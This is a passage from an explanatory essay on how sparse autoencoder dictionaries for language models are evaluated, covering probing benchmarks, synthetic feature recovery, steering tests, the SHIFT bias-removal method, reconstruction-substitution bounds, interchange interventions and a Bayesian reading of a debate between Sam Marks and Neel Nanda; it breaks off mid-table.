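Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that nearly every latent had the wrong direction. The SAE's accuracy on SAEBench's sparse probing tasks only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and its interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but its score on a causal editing test fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The first two scores therefore don't measure whether a latent's direction is the one the model uses.

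Small differences in probing scores are often noise. Chanin reran the standard one-latent test five times on a single Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated that two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap in one-latent accuracy between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs and those with a frozen decoder was about 0.03, although they averaged three runs. Using Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets for the test lowers the threshold to 0.004. Chanin considers this version the most reliable of the measures he audited, but even with it, variants of the same design were hard to tell apart.

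### A test that a perfect dictionary fails

Another SAEBench measure, spurious correlation removal, uses an SAE to repair a biased probe. Suppose a probe is trained to recognise doctors on data where every doctor is male and everyone else is female. The probe can then rely on gender as much as on profession. The test switches off the latents whose average activity differs most between men and women, usually the top 10. Without retraining the probe, it then measures the probe's accuracy on balanced data, where gender and profession are unrelated. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and an unbiased one that switching off the latents closes.

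On the artificial data, Chanin included a perfect dictionary that had the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and output their exact strengths. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin does not explain this result, but a simple calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose "doctor" and "male" have directions at right angles and strengths that vary slightly around 1. In the biased training data they always appear together, so the probe gives them equal weight. Male doctors score about 2 and the other people about 0, so the probe puts its threshold at 1. Now compare a perfect dictionary, which removes "male" completely, with a flawed one whose latent removes only half of it:

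| Person | Before | "Male" removed | Half of "male" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | 2, right | 1, coin flip | 1.5, right |
| Female doctor | 1, coin flip | 1, coin flip | 1, coin flip |
| Other man | 1, coin flip | 0, right | 0.5, right |
| Other woman | 0, right | 0, right | 0, right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |

An unbiased probe would get everyone right, so the perfect dictionary closes none of the gap and the flawed one closes half. The perfect dictionary removes exactly what it should, but the probe's threshold is still set for doctors who have both features. This may not explain the result in Chanin's experiment, where the test switched off ten latents instead of one.

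Switching off more latents made the measure worse. Its rank correlation with MCC fell from 0.65 with 10 latents switched off to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. With a perfect dictionary, switching off only one or two latents would remove the spurious feature in these tasks. If the test switches off 500, nearly all of them represent something else, possibly including the feature the probe is supposed to detect.

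A related measure checks whether switching off latents damages the probe for one class but not for similar classes. With 10 latents, the correlation for this measure was −0.03. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

A low score on a task is evidence against a dictionary only if a true dictionary would have scored higher. Researchers can check this on artificial data before they apply a test to language models. On the test of spurious correlation removal, several worse dictionaries scored higher.

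### Most of the variance, few of the features

Before building their frozen baselines, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data made from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

In one version, all features were equally common. Three of the four SAE designs explained around 70% of the variance but recovered almost no features. With BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every activation, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit left TopK less room to find alternative solutions.

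In the other version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs only 7% to 9%, but all four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance couldn't reveal the difference.

Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common, which makes the result less surprising. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovers only those 8% can therefore reconstruct a lot, and the features that TopK missed are hardly ever active. Missing them may not matter to someone who wants a summary of typical activations, but a rare feature could be important, for instance if it represents a dangerous behaviour that the model shows only in unusual circumstances.

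The ranking of SAE designs is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four designs on the SynthSAEBench data, TopK again recovered the features best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best of five designs on the same data. Their five included the other two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but not plain TopK. The two teams used different training settings, numbers of active latents and measures of recovery, and any of these could have reversed the order.

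### Failure says more than success

All of these artificial activations are sums of fixed directions, most of them inactive at any time. SAEs are designed for this kind of data, but real activations may be different. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test" because an SAE design that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a language model, where they may be false. They infer that current failures come from SAEs and how researchers train them, not from the idea that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs have problems of their own, but can't show that language models have such features, since nobody looked at a language model's features in these tests.

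The inference from failure also requires that the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic version of their test would only be harder, but this isn't obvious. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' formula for the number of dimensions at which recovery becomes possible gives about 203 for Korznikov and colleagues' data, which had 100, and about 420 for SynthSAEBench, which has 768. The SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' test may therefore have faced a harder problem than SAEs on real models do. The directions could still be learned, though, because TopK learned nearly all of them when the features were equally common.

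Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly those features overlap and correlate, so they had to guess these values for their artificial data. SAEs trained on this data reproduce several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction on both the artificial data and language models. This makes it more plausible that the two are hard for SAEs in similar ways, although different causes could produce the same pattern.

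Success on simplified data is harder to extend to language models. TopK's near-perfect recovery shows that it can find features that are sparse, independent directions, but a language model's variables may not have that form. Korznikov and colleagues go further and call TopK's advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because its frozen versions remained competitive on Gemma 2 2B. But that evidence comes from the same scores that they consider unable to show whether an SAE has found true features. By their own argument, TopK could have recovered Gemma's features better than the other designs did without scoring clearly higher.

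### Trained models with some known variables

Researchers can avoid building in this assumption by using a model that has learned its own representation but performs a task they understand. In a board game, the moves determine where every piece is, so researchers can easily label each position. Chanin mentions that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) evaluated SAEs in this way, using the board states of Othello and chess. But these labels describe the game, and showing that they are also the model's variables takes further evidence. For example, a model might track whether a piece belongs to the player who moves next rather than its colour.

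A sentence-completion task comes closer to providing that evidence. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier researchers had worked out which of the model's components do this and what information they pass on. The model detects which name is repeated and where it appears, then uses this information to copy the other name instead.

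Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a supervised dictionary, with directions computed from labels for three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which they first appear. They compared it with SAEs in three ways:

- They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, to see whether it could still do the task. They also removed the reconstructed part, to see whether performance fell.
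- They tried to change an attribute, such as a name, by removing a few of the dictionary's features from the activation and adding a few others. The standard for comparison was the effect of replacing the whole activation with one from a sentence that already had the new attribute.
- They checked whether each feature was active for a recognisable set of sentences.

In the second test, an algorithm selects the features separately for each sentence, so they don't need to mean anything to a person. A dictionary that divides up the information in an unfamiliar way could still do well.

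The supervised dictionary did very well on all three tests. The SAEs also had interpretable features related to the task, but these were less effective for changing the model's output. Changing an attribute took fewer features with SAEs trained only on sentences of this type than with SAEs trained on ordinary web text, but both kinds did worse than the supervised dictionary.

The model itself probably doesn't explain this shortfall. The supervised dictionary shows that GPT-2 small represents these attributes as directions, and that changing them affects later layers. An SAE could have found directions that worked as well, but it did not. Dictionaries other than the supervised one could still be correct. Makelov and colleagues present the supervised dictionary as a benchmark for comparison and note that their tests may miss useful dictionaries that don't match the attributes people chose.

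They also identified two ways SAEs trained on these sentences go wrong, and reproduced both in toy models. In feature occlusion, an SAE learns the stronger of two relevant attributes and misses the other, even if it is only slightly weaker. An attribute's strength in the activation need not match its importance to later layers, so an SAE may miss something the model relies on. In feature over-splitting, an SAE divides a binary attribute, such as the order of the names, into many latents with no clear meaning.

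## Tasks that test the model's own behaviour

Makelov and colleagues judged their SAEs by what GPT-2 small wrote after an edit, whereas the probing studies did not measure a model's output. This difference matters more than the choice of dataset or metric when the question is whether features are the model's true variables. A task can use an SAE to help predict a human label, such as "harmful" or "French", to change the model's output, such as by getting it to write about baseball, or to predict what the model will do after an untried change.

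### Why labels do not reach the later layers

Suppose a tiny network reads "The teacher" or "The teachers" and has to continue with "is" or "are". Its activation has three entries, $\mathbf{h} = (n, 0, n)$, where $n$ is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one. The next layer computes

$$s = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3,$$

and the network writes "are" if $s$ is positive and "is" if it is negative.

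The first and third entries both predict the noun's number with an AUC of 1, but the network uses only the third. If the next layer read only the first entry instead, both AUCs would still be 1, because computing them doesn't involve running that layer. The same is true for any label, dictionary and probe, so probing scores can't show which variables the later layers use.

Editing an activation can show which entries the later layers use, because the edited activation has to pass through them. If the noun is plural, the network still outputs "are" when the first entry is set to −1. If the third entry is set to −1 instead, $s$ becomes −1 and the network outputs "is".

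In the discussion where Marks criticised the DeepMind experiments, a commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead of human labels, for example whether the model will refuse a request it has only partly read. This would remove the mismatch between the benchmark's concept and the model's, since the label would be something the model does. But unless the activation is changed, the prediction is still only a correlation. In the tiny network, the first entry also predicts perfectly whether the network will write "are", even though the network doesn't use that entry.

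Predicting the effect of a change is also a stricter test than producing one. Someone who only wants to steer a model can try many latents and strengths and keep whatever works. A researcher making a prediction has to commit to it before seeing the result, and can also predict which changes should have no effect.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

Steering means changing what a model writes by editing its activations, usually by adding a multiple of some direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model write about a given concept, using two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods received 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

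For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing, so a method can't succeed by forcing the concept into gibberish. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five.

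They also measured how well most of the methods detected each concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
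| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Dense probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence about SAE features. It shows that the model can write about the concept when asked, without identifying any variable the model uses to do so.

The comparison with difference in means is more relevant because that method edits the same layer as the SAE. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the result to the layer's activations. It beat the SAE latent in about 60% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. For many concepts, then, the layer contains a direction that affects the output more usefully than the latent whose description matches the concept.

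However, the dense probe, which is also supervised, steered worse than the SAE even though it was among the best detectors. StefanHex's example about truth suggests that this is because the best direction for detecting a feature can differ from the feature's own direction, which the difference between the averages recovers. Similarly, choosing latents with the labelled examples raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

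Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A latent that is described as "baseball" but represents sports scores will fail this test even if it matches one of the model's variables exactly.

### Selecting latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame poor steering on the choice of latents. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which mainly affect its output. To tell them apart, they compare a latent's decoder direction with the model's output weights to list the tokens the latent should promote. They then run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," and strongly boost the latent. The latent's output score measures how much more likely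 the highest-ranked token on the list becomes.

One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. When the researchers boosted it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent for hair in a later layer had an output score of 0.81, and boosting it to a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Latents that scored highly as both input and output features were rare.

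Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but much of it came from rerunning the experiment, not from selection. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why scores rose in the rerun. Selection raised their own scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their results without selection. They did not rerun the competing methods, whose scores might have risen too. The selected average also excludes concepts whose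 latents failed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 average includes them.

Their distinction makes bad steering weaker evidence that a dictionary is wrong. A variable that records what the model has just read could feed into many later computations without making any particular word more likely. Similarly, Lewis Smith's loop counter is a variable in a program, but nobody could use it to steer the program towards a topic. A latent that steers well does have a causal effect, but a researcher who keeps only such latents learns little about the ones discarded.

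In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed how latents were labelled as well as how they were selected. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. The comparison is loose because the concepts were different, and the new ones were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them.

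A side result from Jørgensen and Hansen matters more for faithfulness. They had used the output score as one of their filters, and removing it made only a modest difference. Latents that they chose only for firing on posts about a topic also tended to make the model write about that topic. One would expect this if those latents matched variables that later layers use, though Jørgensen and Hansen found it surprising. This need not conflict with Arad and colleagues' results, since their input score measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens it promotes, which is narrower than tracking a topic. But the result covers only the 50 best matches per forum, from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

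It is also hard to identify individual variables by steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set to steer with, and that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. If several similar latents have the same effect, we can't tell from that effect which one is the variable, or whether the SAE has split one variable among them.

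### Removing a bias that no label isolates

In a steering test, a researcher names a concept and looks for a latent that produces it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used latents to find and remove a cue they had no labels for, using a method they call SHIFT.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender much more often than their profession.

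SHIFT starts by finding the latents that affect the classifier's output. The general measure of an effect compares two inputs. If $m$ is some number computed from the output and $a$ is the value of a latent, the effect is

$$m\big(x \mid a \text{ set to its value on } x'\big) - m(x).$$

For example, $x$ could be "The teacher", $x'$ could be "The teachers", and $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For the biographies, which don't come in pairs, Marks and colleagues instead estimated the effect of setting each latent to zero. They found 67 relevant latents and read texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as latents that promote language associated with women, and switched off all 55.

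| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier gets wrong most often among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

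This is stronger evidence than a probing score. For each of 55 latents, someone read what the latent responds to and predicted that removing it would reduce the dependence on gender without harming the recognition of professions. Removing all 55 worked at least as well as removing latents selected using gender labels. When Marks and colleagues tried the same with neurons, they could interpret essentially none of them.

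Marks, one of the lead researchers, cites a later finding that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which makes the task look easier. He says this makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on more complicated biases. He still thinks the basic argument for it holds, because sometimes no available data may separate a wanted behaviour from an unwanted one. For instance, it may be hard to distinguish a model that states its own beliefs from one that repeats the beliefs of the people it is talking to. Another commenter doubts this problem will arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.

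For the claim about true variables, the word-deletion result matters in a different way. If deleting words such as "she" removes most of the bias, a dictionary may need little more than latents for those words to succeed. Heap and colleagues found latents for single words even in randomised networks. SHIFT's success therefore shows that some latents lie on the path from the text to the classifier's answer, but it asks very little of the rest of the dictionary. (SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal, on which Chanin's perfect dictionary did badly, is based on SHIFT.)

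### How an edit can work for the wrong reason

Even a successful edit may reveal little about how a model normally works. In the tiny network, the second entry is always 0, but the next layer would respond strongly if it weren't. Subtracting 1 from it after a plural noun gives $s = -2 + 1 = -1$, so the network writes "is", even though the second entry never affects the network's output without the edit.

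One defence is to use only naturally occurring values, by replacing an entry's value with its value on another input instead of adding an arbitrary amount. For the second entry, this replaces 0 with 0, which changes nothing, so the test correctly shows no effect.

But a researcher who can choose any direction can still go wrong, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warned. Take the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which combines the unused first entry with the silent second one. The plural activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the singular one is $(-1, 0, -1)$. Replacing the plural activation's component along this direction with the singular one's gives

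$$(1, 0, 1) - (1, 1, 0) = (0, -1, 1), \qquad s = 2(-1) + 1 = -1.$$

The network outputs "is" with exactly the same score as it does for a real singular noun. The edit caused this by moving information from the first entry into the second. The third entry, which normally carries the noun's number to the output, never changed. Anyone who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the direction carries the number to the output.

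Two checks reveal the problem. Swapping the first or second entry alone has no effect, and the edited activation has a −1 where the network always has a 0. Both checks are harder to run on a language model because it has overlapping directions instead of separate entries, and because nobody has a list of the activations that can occur.

Rejecting every direction that contains an unused part would be too strict. The difference between the average plural and singular activations points along $(1, 0, 1)$, which includes the unused first entry. Swapping along that direction turns the plural activation into exactly the singular one, and the third entry affects the model's behaviour as it normally does, so including the unused entry does no harm.

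Steering experiments are especially prone to the problem because they often push activations far outside their normal range. To calculate output scores, Arad and colleagues boosted a latent by ten times the strength of the most active latent. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made the model follow its instructions less well, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "*controlled damage*". Korznikov and colleagues found that soft-frozen SAEs edited facts as well as fully trained ones, which also suggests that a successful edit doesn't require a correct dictionary.

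### Substituting the reconstruction

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the model could still do its task when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. If the SAE has kept everything the later layers need, the output should stay the same. This tests the whole dictionary at once, without anyone choosing a concept.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, built a formal guarantee on this substitution. They measure a model's loss in bits per token, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They run the SAE on a calibration sample, record which latents appear, and prove that

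$$R(M) \;\le\; R(\text{patched}) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta.$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's average loss on new text, and $R(\text{patched})$ is the loss after substituting a reconstruction that uses only the recorded latents. $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss caused by reconstruction, $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs an unrecorded latent, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds allowances for the limited size of the test sample. It counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

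At layer 30 of that model, the three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049, which add up to 7.17 bits. Earlier layers did much worse:

| Layer | Loss after substitution | Same top token as the original | Bound, without sampling allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | 26.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.0 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 |

The original model's loss was 5.3 bits. Layers 4 to 16 can't pass with any amount of test data, while layers 20 to 30 can.

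Passing is a weak requirement, though. Substitution nearly always raises the loss, so the damage enters the bound twice, once through the patched model's loss and once through $\epsilon$. The bound is therefore roughly the original loss plus twice the damage, and an SAE can pass as long as the damage is below about

$$\frac{16.97 - 5.29}{2} \approx 5.8 \text{ bits per token},$$

which would more than double the model's loss. At layer 20 the SAE passes even though the patched model's most likely token matches the original's only 36% of the time. The table is more informative than the pass mark. Some of the damage may also come from the test itself, since Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest latents whether or not the SAE's own design used such a limit.

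They limit their claim to predictions and say that the certificate does not cover the meaning or causal role of individual features. When they shuffled the latents, so that each latent's strength went to another latent's direction, the damage grew substantially. This shows that the learned pairing of strengths and directions matters for reconstruction, but they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling.

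Substitution has a more basic limitation, because the later layers receive only the reconstruction, not the latents. In the earlier example with coloured shapes, the dictionary of separate colours and shapes and the dictionary of combinations both reconstruct every activation perfectly. Substituting either reconstruction therefore leaves every output unchanged, so no substitution test on those objects could favour the faithful dictionary.

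#### Keeping only part of the dictionary

A more specific prediction is which few latents matter for a behaviour. Marks and colleagues tested this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They kept a small circuit of latents, set everything else to its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

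But the components included the SAEs' reconstruction errors. These errors held only 1% to 15% of the variance, yet removing those in the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. For sentences in which a clause separates the subject from the verb, Marks and colleagues described a circuit of 86 components that detects the subject's number and carries it to the end of the clause. That circuit accounted for 21% of the performance, so the description leaves out most of what the model does.

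#### The right output by another mechanism

A sparse network can match a layer's outputs perfectly and still use the wrong mechanism. Some researchers train such networks to imitate a layer's computation, not just to reconstruct its activations. Suppose the layer adds two numbers, and 2 + 2 is far more common in the training data than any other sum. Sparsity then favours a latent that fires only for 2 + 2 and outputs 4, because this needs one active latent instead of several.

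The imitation gives the right answer on every training example, but it has a special case for 2 + 2 that the layer lacks. Changing one of the twos to 2.1 inside the network could reveal the difference. The real layer would give 4.1, so a latent that still writes 4 would be wrong. A substitution test on ordinary text would never include that case.

### Swapping variables between inputs

An interchange intervention tests a claim about one variable. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the variable's value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Marks and colleagues use the same operation to measure effects and find important latents, but an interchange intervention requires the researcher to specify the new output in advance.

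Suppose a network adds three numbers. At some layer, its activation stores all three numbers, and one latent holds the sum of the first two. The first input is 1, 2, 3 and the second is 4, 5, 6. Copying the latent's value from the second run into the first changes it from 3 to 9, while the stored numbers remain 1, 2 and 3. The answer depends on what the later layers do:

| What the later layers do | Answer after the swap |
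|---|---|
| Add the latent to the third number | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Ignore the latent and add the three stored numbers | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Average the latent with a second copy of the sum, then add the third number | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The swap can distinguish the three cases, but a probe could not, because the latent predicts the sum of the first two numbers perfectly in all of them.

Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole explanation. The explanation is a small program, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and a statement of where the network stores each of the program's variables. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every pair of inputs, swapping variables in the program gives the same answer as swapping the corresponding parts of the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the program and the network agree.

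Such tests can distinguish dictionaries that substitution can't. In the example with coloured shapes, copying the values of the "blue" and "red" latents from a red circle into the run on a blue square gives the activation of a red square, as it should. With the dictionary of combinations, no choice of latents achieves this. Depending on which latents one copies, the result is the blue square, the red circle, both at once or nothing.

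But this result does not show that the later layers read colour and shape separately. The swap produces exactly the activation that a red square normally has, so the model will respond as it does to a red square even if its later layers treat the four objects as unrelated cases. The test with the three numbers was more informative because it created a conflict that never occurs naturally, a sum of 9 next to the numbers 1 and 2. However, such conflicts bring back the risk of the silent second entry, where an unnatural activation triggers a route the model doesn't normally use. Edits that stay within normal activations avoid this risk but provide little evidence about the later layers.

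#### How flexible the mapping may be

The result also depends on how freely researchers may define where a variable is stored. Suppose the network has memorised the answer to every set of three numbers and never adds the first two. If its activation determines the three numbers, a flexible enough procedure can recover them, add the first two, and report the sum as the variable. To set the variable to 9 in the run on 1, 2, 3, the procedure can replace the whole activation with the one for 4, 5, 3. The network then answers 12, which matches the program's output.

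This works for every pair of inputs, so the memorising network passes perfectly. Any other program that calculates the right answers could pass similarly, because the procedure performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. If the mapping is unrestricted, passing shows little more than that the network gives the right answers and its activations still contain the inputs.

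SAE latents allow much less freedom, because the encoder fixes how to read a latent's value and changing that value can only move the activation along one direction. Passing many swaps under these restrictions is a far harder test, especially if the researcher chose the latent before seeing the results. But restricting the test to single directions can also lead researchers to reject a true explanation. If Engels and colleagues are right that some features need several dimensions at once, no single latent could pass a test for such a feature, even in a model that uses it.

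## How much a win or a loss should change one's mind

Tests that intervene on a model give more evidence about its variables than probing does, but when opinion turned against SAEs in 2025, much of the discussion was about their losses to probes. Sam Marks, who co-led the work on SHIFT, and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, disagreed about how much those losses should count.

### What Marks and Nanda disagreed about

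Nanda described the original hope for SAEs as having three parts. SAEs would find concepts that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. He considered the first part still promising but weak on its own, and saw the probing experiments as tests of the other two. He wrote that a complete and crisp decomposition "should have worked better".

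Marks denied that the experiments tested either part, because he thought sparse probes might do no better even with a perfect decomposition. He saw the losses as a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen no strong reason to expect it to help. Nanda replied that he would have been happy if SAE probes had done only slightly worse than dense ones, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts. He added that his own team disagreed about how much to infer from this one experiment.

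"The right concepts" could mean the ones the task needs or the ones the model uses. Smith and colleagues concluded that the result is evidence against SAEs being the right tool for what they want to do in practice. This conclusion is about utility and doesn't depend on which kind of concept the SAEs missed.

The same distinction came up in the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A commenter imagined an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and every direction perfectly aligned with one of the model's features. The commenter thought it would be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes but might still lose this comparison. The reply was that the results are indeed consistent with SAEs that "faithfully capture the model's ontology and not the things we want", but that such SAEs are substantially less useful for practical tasks.

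Nanda changed his mind partly because of the probing results, but he also cited failures on other tasks, such as unlearning (removing a body of knowledge from a model), and defects such as absorption and missing features. He thought the few successes were niche, contrived or confined to discovery. Marks agreed that the defects count against SAEs specifically, at least for anyone who had not expected them, but he disagreed about the tasks.

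#### Two lessons from a strong baseline

If an SAE does something that looks impressive and someone then finds a simple method that does it equally well, Marks concludes that the task was easier than it seemed, so the SAE's success is weaker validation of SAEs. Marks also concludes that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than people thought, so the field as a whole matters less.

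The weight each lesson gets depends on the baseline. Marks and others ran an auditing game in which researchers tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. That search involves no interpretability, so he takes almost entirely the second lesson from it. When researchers used logistic regression to find the flaws in Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, they inspected what the probe responded to. That is arguably interpretability too, so the credit mostly moves from SAEs to another interpretability method.

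Marks does not consider a dense probe interpretability if someone uses it only as a classifier, without looking at its direction. He therefore thinks SAEs' losses to such probes should lower people's opinion of interpretability more than their opinion of SAEs. Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, accepted much of this and had become less optimistic about interpretability generally, but still thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort spent on them.

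Neither lesson is about the model's variables. A dictionary doesn't become less faithful when someone finds an easier way to do the task.

Marks exempts experiments in which a person keeps or discards latents by their meaning, as in SHIFT. This fits his view that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolate the part that matters. The only other technique he knows of that can work under SHIFT's conditions is the concept bottleneck network, which predicts from a set of human concepts. Repeated failures at SHIFT-like tasks would therefore be harder for him to explain away.

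### The disagreement as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Let $T$ be the claim that an SAE's latents are the model's true variables, and $L$ the event that its sparse probes lose to dense probes. Then

$$P(T\mid L) = \frac{P(L\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(L\mid T)\,P(T) + P(L\mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}.$$

All the probabilities below are invented, and only the way they combine matters. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 0.3 beforehand. They think that true features would lose 70% of the time, because of the many ways in which a good dictionary can lose, and that wrong features would lose 95% of the time. After a loss, the probability is

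$$\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{0.7\times 0.3 + 0.95\times 0.7} = 0.24.$$

| Result | Probability if features are true | Probability if features are wrong | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Win | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Win, if wrong features often win | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

A loss changes this person's mind little because they gave it a probability of 0.875 before seeing any result. A win would change it a lot because they considered a win much less likely if the features were wrong than if they were right.

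That asymmetry disappears if wrong dictionaries win a quarter of the time. The frozen baselines make this possibility worth taking seriously, although they came close to trained SAEs rather than beating dense probes. A weak baseline can produce such wins more directly, as Kantamneni and colleagues' pooling experiment showed.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose wrong features win only 5% of the time, but researchers try 20 independent tasks and publish if they win at least one. They will have a win to publish 64% of the time if the features are wrong, and almost always if they are true. Someone who hears only that SAEs won somewhere should then raise their probability that the features are true from 0.3 to 0.40, not to 0.72. Smith and colleagues argue, without numbers, that one success doesn't show that a method will work in less cherry-picked cases, and that one failure may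 come from a badly chosen task.

Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a basis of true representations might give only a mild advantage, which is in effect a claim about $P(L\mid T)$, the probability of a loss if the features are true. If true features would lose 90% of the time instead of 70%, a loss lowers the probability that the features are true only from 0.3 to 0.29. This caveat is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, which lists a failure to "represent complex concepts" among the critical weaknesses that the experiments exposed. If true representations would do hardly any better, poor probing scores can't show that the dictionary's representations are bad. Their description of the study as a single data point is easier to defend.

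#### The size of the gap

Nanda's argument needs two kinds of loss. Keep the same overall chance of losing, but divide it up:

| Result | Probability if true | Probability if wrong | Belief afterwards, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
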